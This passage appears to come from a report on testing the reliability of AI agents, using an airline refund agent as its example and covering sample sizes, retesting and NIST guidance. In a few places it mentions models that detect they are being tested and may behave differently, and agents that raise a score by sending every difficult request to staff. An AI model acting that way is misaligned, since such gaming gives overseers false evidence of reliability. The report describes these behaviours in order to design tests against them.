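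The tester can avoid this by treating the corrected agent as a new version. Pan and colleagues recommend this for systems that update themselves, and compare each update to a repair, after which an engineer retests the machine to see whether it fails less often. If the tester calculates consistency separately for each version, the agent scores 1 on both Monday and Wednesday.

However, if a new version number were enough to justify a change, even harmful changes would be accepted. Before the retest, the supervisor should therefore write down what the correction should change and what should stay the same, because it is easy to call every change intended after seeing the results. Here, insured economy customers who are ill should now get a refund. The agent should still refuse uninsured economy customers who are ill and insured ones who have simply changed their minds, and it should still ask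 for an explicit yes before cancelling. Some cases, such as a customer whose child is ill, need a ruling before the retest.

The tester then runs the corrected agent on both lists. Because an agent's results can vary even without a correction, the tester also runs the cases that should stay the same on a control, a copy of the agent that never received the correction. Suppose the corrected and uncorrected copies reach different results in 9% of paired runs. If two uncorrected copies differ in 7%, the correction has had little effect on these cases.

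Learning also makes accountability harder. By the time a customer complains, the version of the agent that refused her may no longer exist. The airline should save the policy text and the agent's memory file with every version so that an investigator can replay the decision.

### A test programme for the refund agent

The programme below combines methods described earlier. It is an illustration and not an established standard.

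The airline first lists the requests the agent may handle and grades the possible failures. A confusing explanation might be minor, a wrong refund serious, and cancelling a stranger's booking severe.

It then writes two sets of 100 tasks. The fixed set is the same on every test date, so a change in its score cannot come from new tasks. The fresh set contains the same kinds of request with new customers, fares and dates. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating tests this way, partly because an agent cannot look up the answers online. If the score rises only on the fixed set, the agent or its engineers have probably adapted to the test.

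Someone has to check the answers to the fresh tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that grading errors can distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. But for GPT-5.2, removing the faulty airline tasks raised both scores by similar amounts, as the earlier figures show. Each increase was larger than most of the changes a tester would be looking for.

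The agent attempts each task five times on each test date. The tester records the versions of the model, scaffold, prompts, tools and policy text. The tester also records the versions of the models that play the customer and judge the runs, because a stricter judge could lower every score even if the agent had not changed. These records also help after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, which found that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions. The workshop report stresses the need for detailed records of models, agents, data sources and suppliers.

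To test responsiveness, the tester has a simulated supervisor object to right and wrong decisions in the same words. The score is the difference between how often the agent changes its wrong decisions and how often it changes its right ones, as described earlier. The tester repeats the corrected cases in later sessions, with an uncorrected copy of the agent for comparison, and then adds them permanently to the fixed set so the airline will notice if a later update undoes the correction. Halfway through some runs, a manager orders the agent to stop, and the tester counts the tool calls it makes afterwards.

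To test accountability, the tester picks 100 runs at random, splits each closing message into claims and checks each one against the logs. An outsider who has only the logs then tries to trace each refund to a customer's request.

The airline's staff should also regrade a random sample of real refunds each week, because testing with simulated customers is not enough. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that controlled tests cannot reproduce all the ways people use a system. They add that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

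The whole programme runs before launch and after any change to the model, prompts, tools or policy. It should also run at regular intervals even if the airline has changed nothing, because a supplier may have made changes. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends the same, noting that developers update their models often and that newer models are not always more reliable.

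### Separating a changed agent from a changed world

Suppose the refund agent succeeded on 90% of fresh tasks in March and 91% in September, after the airline had switched to a newer model. The difference between the models may be larger than one percentage point, because customers may have started to send harder requests or the booking system may have changed its format. To find out, the airline can keep the March version and run it on the September tasks too.

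| | March tasks and tools | September tasks and tools |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 90% | 84% |
| September version | Not tested | 91% |

The March version lost six points because conditions had become harder, and the September version scores seven points higher than it under the new conditions. Comparing only the March version's score in March with the September version's score in September would have shown a one-point gain and hidden both changes. If the airline also runs the September version on the March tasks, it can learn whether that version is better in general or only suits the new conditions better.

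This works only if the old version stays the same. The airline has to freeze its prompts, scaffold and memory, and the model's supplier has to keep the same model available. If the supplier plans to retire the model, the airline should run both versions side by side before it does. Running them on the same days also exposes both to the same server faults.

The tester needs to know how much an agent's scores vary when nothing changes. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), which studies cheaper ways to retest coding agents, distinguishes between running the same agent again, changing its model or settings, and changing the framework around the model. Any difference between reruns of the same agent is noise. If two tests of the same version differ by three points, a three-point gain for a new version is weak evidence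 of improvement. After a change of framework, past runs may no longer represent how the agent works. A company that saves money by running only a few tasks, chosen from past results, should therefore return to the full set when it replaces the framework.

### How many runs the tests need

If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so 3,000 failure-free runs lower it to about 0.1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

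Published results often involve far fewer runs. Qi and colleagues report that new safeguards cut one agent's violation rate from 16.7% to 4.2%. With 24 scenarios, this means violations fell from four to one, which could easily be chance. When they applied the safeguards to 13 systems, two scored perfectly on 100 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real work, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 3%.

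Detecting a decline takes more runs. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether an agent has become worse, gives the number needed for each version as

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

where p_b is the old success rate, p_c is the new one and δ is the fall between them. The z terms come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm (α) and of missing a real fall (β). With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, known as 80% power, a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 540 runs per version. This formula tests only for a fall. A two-sided test, which can also detect an improvement, takes about 685.

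| Fall in success rate | Independent runs per date (two-sided test, 80% power) |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 685 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,840 |
| 99% to 98% | about 2,320 |

By the same calculation, running τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks five times each could reliably detect only a fall of about 13 percentage points or more from 90%, even if all 130 runs were independent.

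*AgentAssay* also requires the observed fall to be at least δ before it counts as a decline. This undermines the 80% figure, because if the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time and the method would miss it. A tester who wants to catch a five-point fall should set a lower minimum, such as three points.

Runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so they are not independent. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the tester must multiply the required number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, this raises the number from 685 to 2,055, spread over 411 tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out and fewer runs may be enough, but the result then applies only to those tasks. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends generalized linear mixed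 models (GLMMs), which can separate differences between tasks from variation between runs. In data from 22 language models, GLMMs often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each monthly comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent comparisons have a 46% chance of at least one. The tester should therefore check a worrying result with new runs before the airline withdraws the agent, unless the failures are severe.

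Failures in real use also need a denominator, such as the number of requests. Pan and colleagues used miles when they analysed records of self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019, in which companies reported each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied more than the standard formula assumes, and after allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from zero. An airline could similarly misread a trend in complaints about its refund agent, since one fault can produce many complaints in the same week.

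### Where to set the thresholds

An agent needs a higher success rate when nobody checks its work. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 2% of them wrong. If staff review every decision and catch 90% of the mistakes, 20 get through. Without review, all 200 would get through, and the agent would have to raise its success rate from 98% to 99.8% to bring the number back down to 20.

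This calculation depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the airline's staff caught mistakes at the same rate, about 173 of the 200 would still get through, and the review would be a poor reason to accept a less reliable agent. The airline should test its reviewers before relying on them. It can then extend the agent's authority in stages, starting with drafting refunds for staff, then paying small refunds that the airline can reverse, and later paying larger ones.

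Severe failures need a separate limit because an average can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score, but their safety score is itself an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a violation of the highest severity (1) in 1% of runs or one of the lowest severity (0.25) in 4% of runs. The airline should therefore set a limit on severe failures alone, such as none in 3,000 runs.

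Testing is rarely a practical way to show that a failure is extremely rare. Showing that it happens in at most one in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 runs without that failure. Preventing the damage is usually more practical, for example by capping payments or giving the agent a cancellation tool that cannot open another customer's booking.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to raise the score without improving the agent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security. For example, an agent might pass by sending every difficult request to staff. Pan and colleagues would sensibly count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person, but an agent that asked about everything could then have a perfect success rate. The tester should therefore report the share of requests that the agent completes alongside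 its success rate, and hide the fresh tasks from the agent's developers.

### The Princeton recommendations and the case against certification

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that testers repeat tasks, vary the conditions and retest over time. They also recommend that developers design agents for reliability as well as capability, and that organisations use reliability scores and incident reports when deciding whether to deploy an agent, with stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. They suggest that calibration and safety have improved most because developers trained for them, but they cannot confirm this because the companies do not disclose how they train their models.

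In their response to NIST, the Princeton researchers also propose an incident reporting system like the one in aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously. Each report would identify the kind of failure, such as inconsistency or poor prediction. They would set different thresholds for different uses, so a chatbot that handles money would need higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant. For autonomous work in critical infrastructure, they again suggest a range of 99.9% to 99.999%. In March 2026, they said no agent came close to it.

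The team's wording on certification is stronger on its dashboard than in its paper. The paper says an organisation "could require" minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot into production. On the dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* says organisations "should require reliability certification before deployment".

The main objection to certifying agents from benchmarks is that test tasks differ from real work, which Qi and colleagues call the representativeness gap. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 50% of unusual ones. It would score about 93% on a benchmark where 5% of tasks are unusual, but would succeed on only about 82% of an airline's real requests if 30% of those were unusual. Benchmarks may also leave out the rare events that do the most damage. Qi and colleagues propose choosing scenarios according to how often they occur and giving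 extra weight to those with serious consequences. An airline can estimate these frequencies from its own records, but an outside certifier would find that difficult for an agent that many different customers use.

A certificate can go out of date as soon as someone changes a prompt or a tool. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies might use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early, and that a consistent, well-calibrated agent can still pursue the wrong goal.

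These objections apply more strongly to a passing result than to a failing one. An agent that gives different answers to the same simple request in a quiet test environment is unlikely to do better with real customers. A benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to reject an agent, but approval should also depend on tests on the company's own tasks and a limited trial with real requests.

### What official guidance asks for

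The clearest requirements come from an addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, which states that government agencies "must" test agents against unexpected inputs and evaluate how they interact with their tools, environment and memory. The supporting points include measuring success rates, checking that decisions are traceable, confirming that agents stay within their access controls and reviewing them periodically. Agencies must also assess whether an agent chooses suitable tools and retrieves stored information accurately. The statement on evaluation sets no minimum score or number of runs, and it does not include comparing how an agent responds to right and wrong corrections.

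NIST's recent guidance is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models and agents. The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treated the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement and asked testers to report the worst outcomes and publish transcripts. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also covers automated evaluations.

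For agents already in use, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service keeps running, how the system affects its users, how secure it is, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects society more widely. They found that agreed methods are still at an early stage. Their March 2026 report sets no requirements and leaves open who should monitor a system and how often.

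In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published more specific advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence and checking containment before an agent resumes work. The title reflects a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

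On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access. The principles call for agents to have limited, temporary permissions and for a record of their actions that the agents cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.
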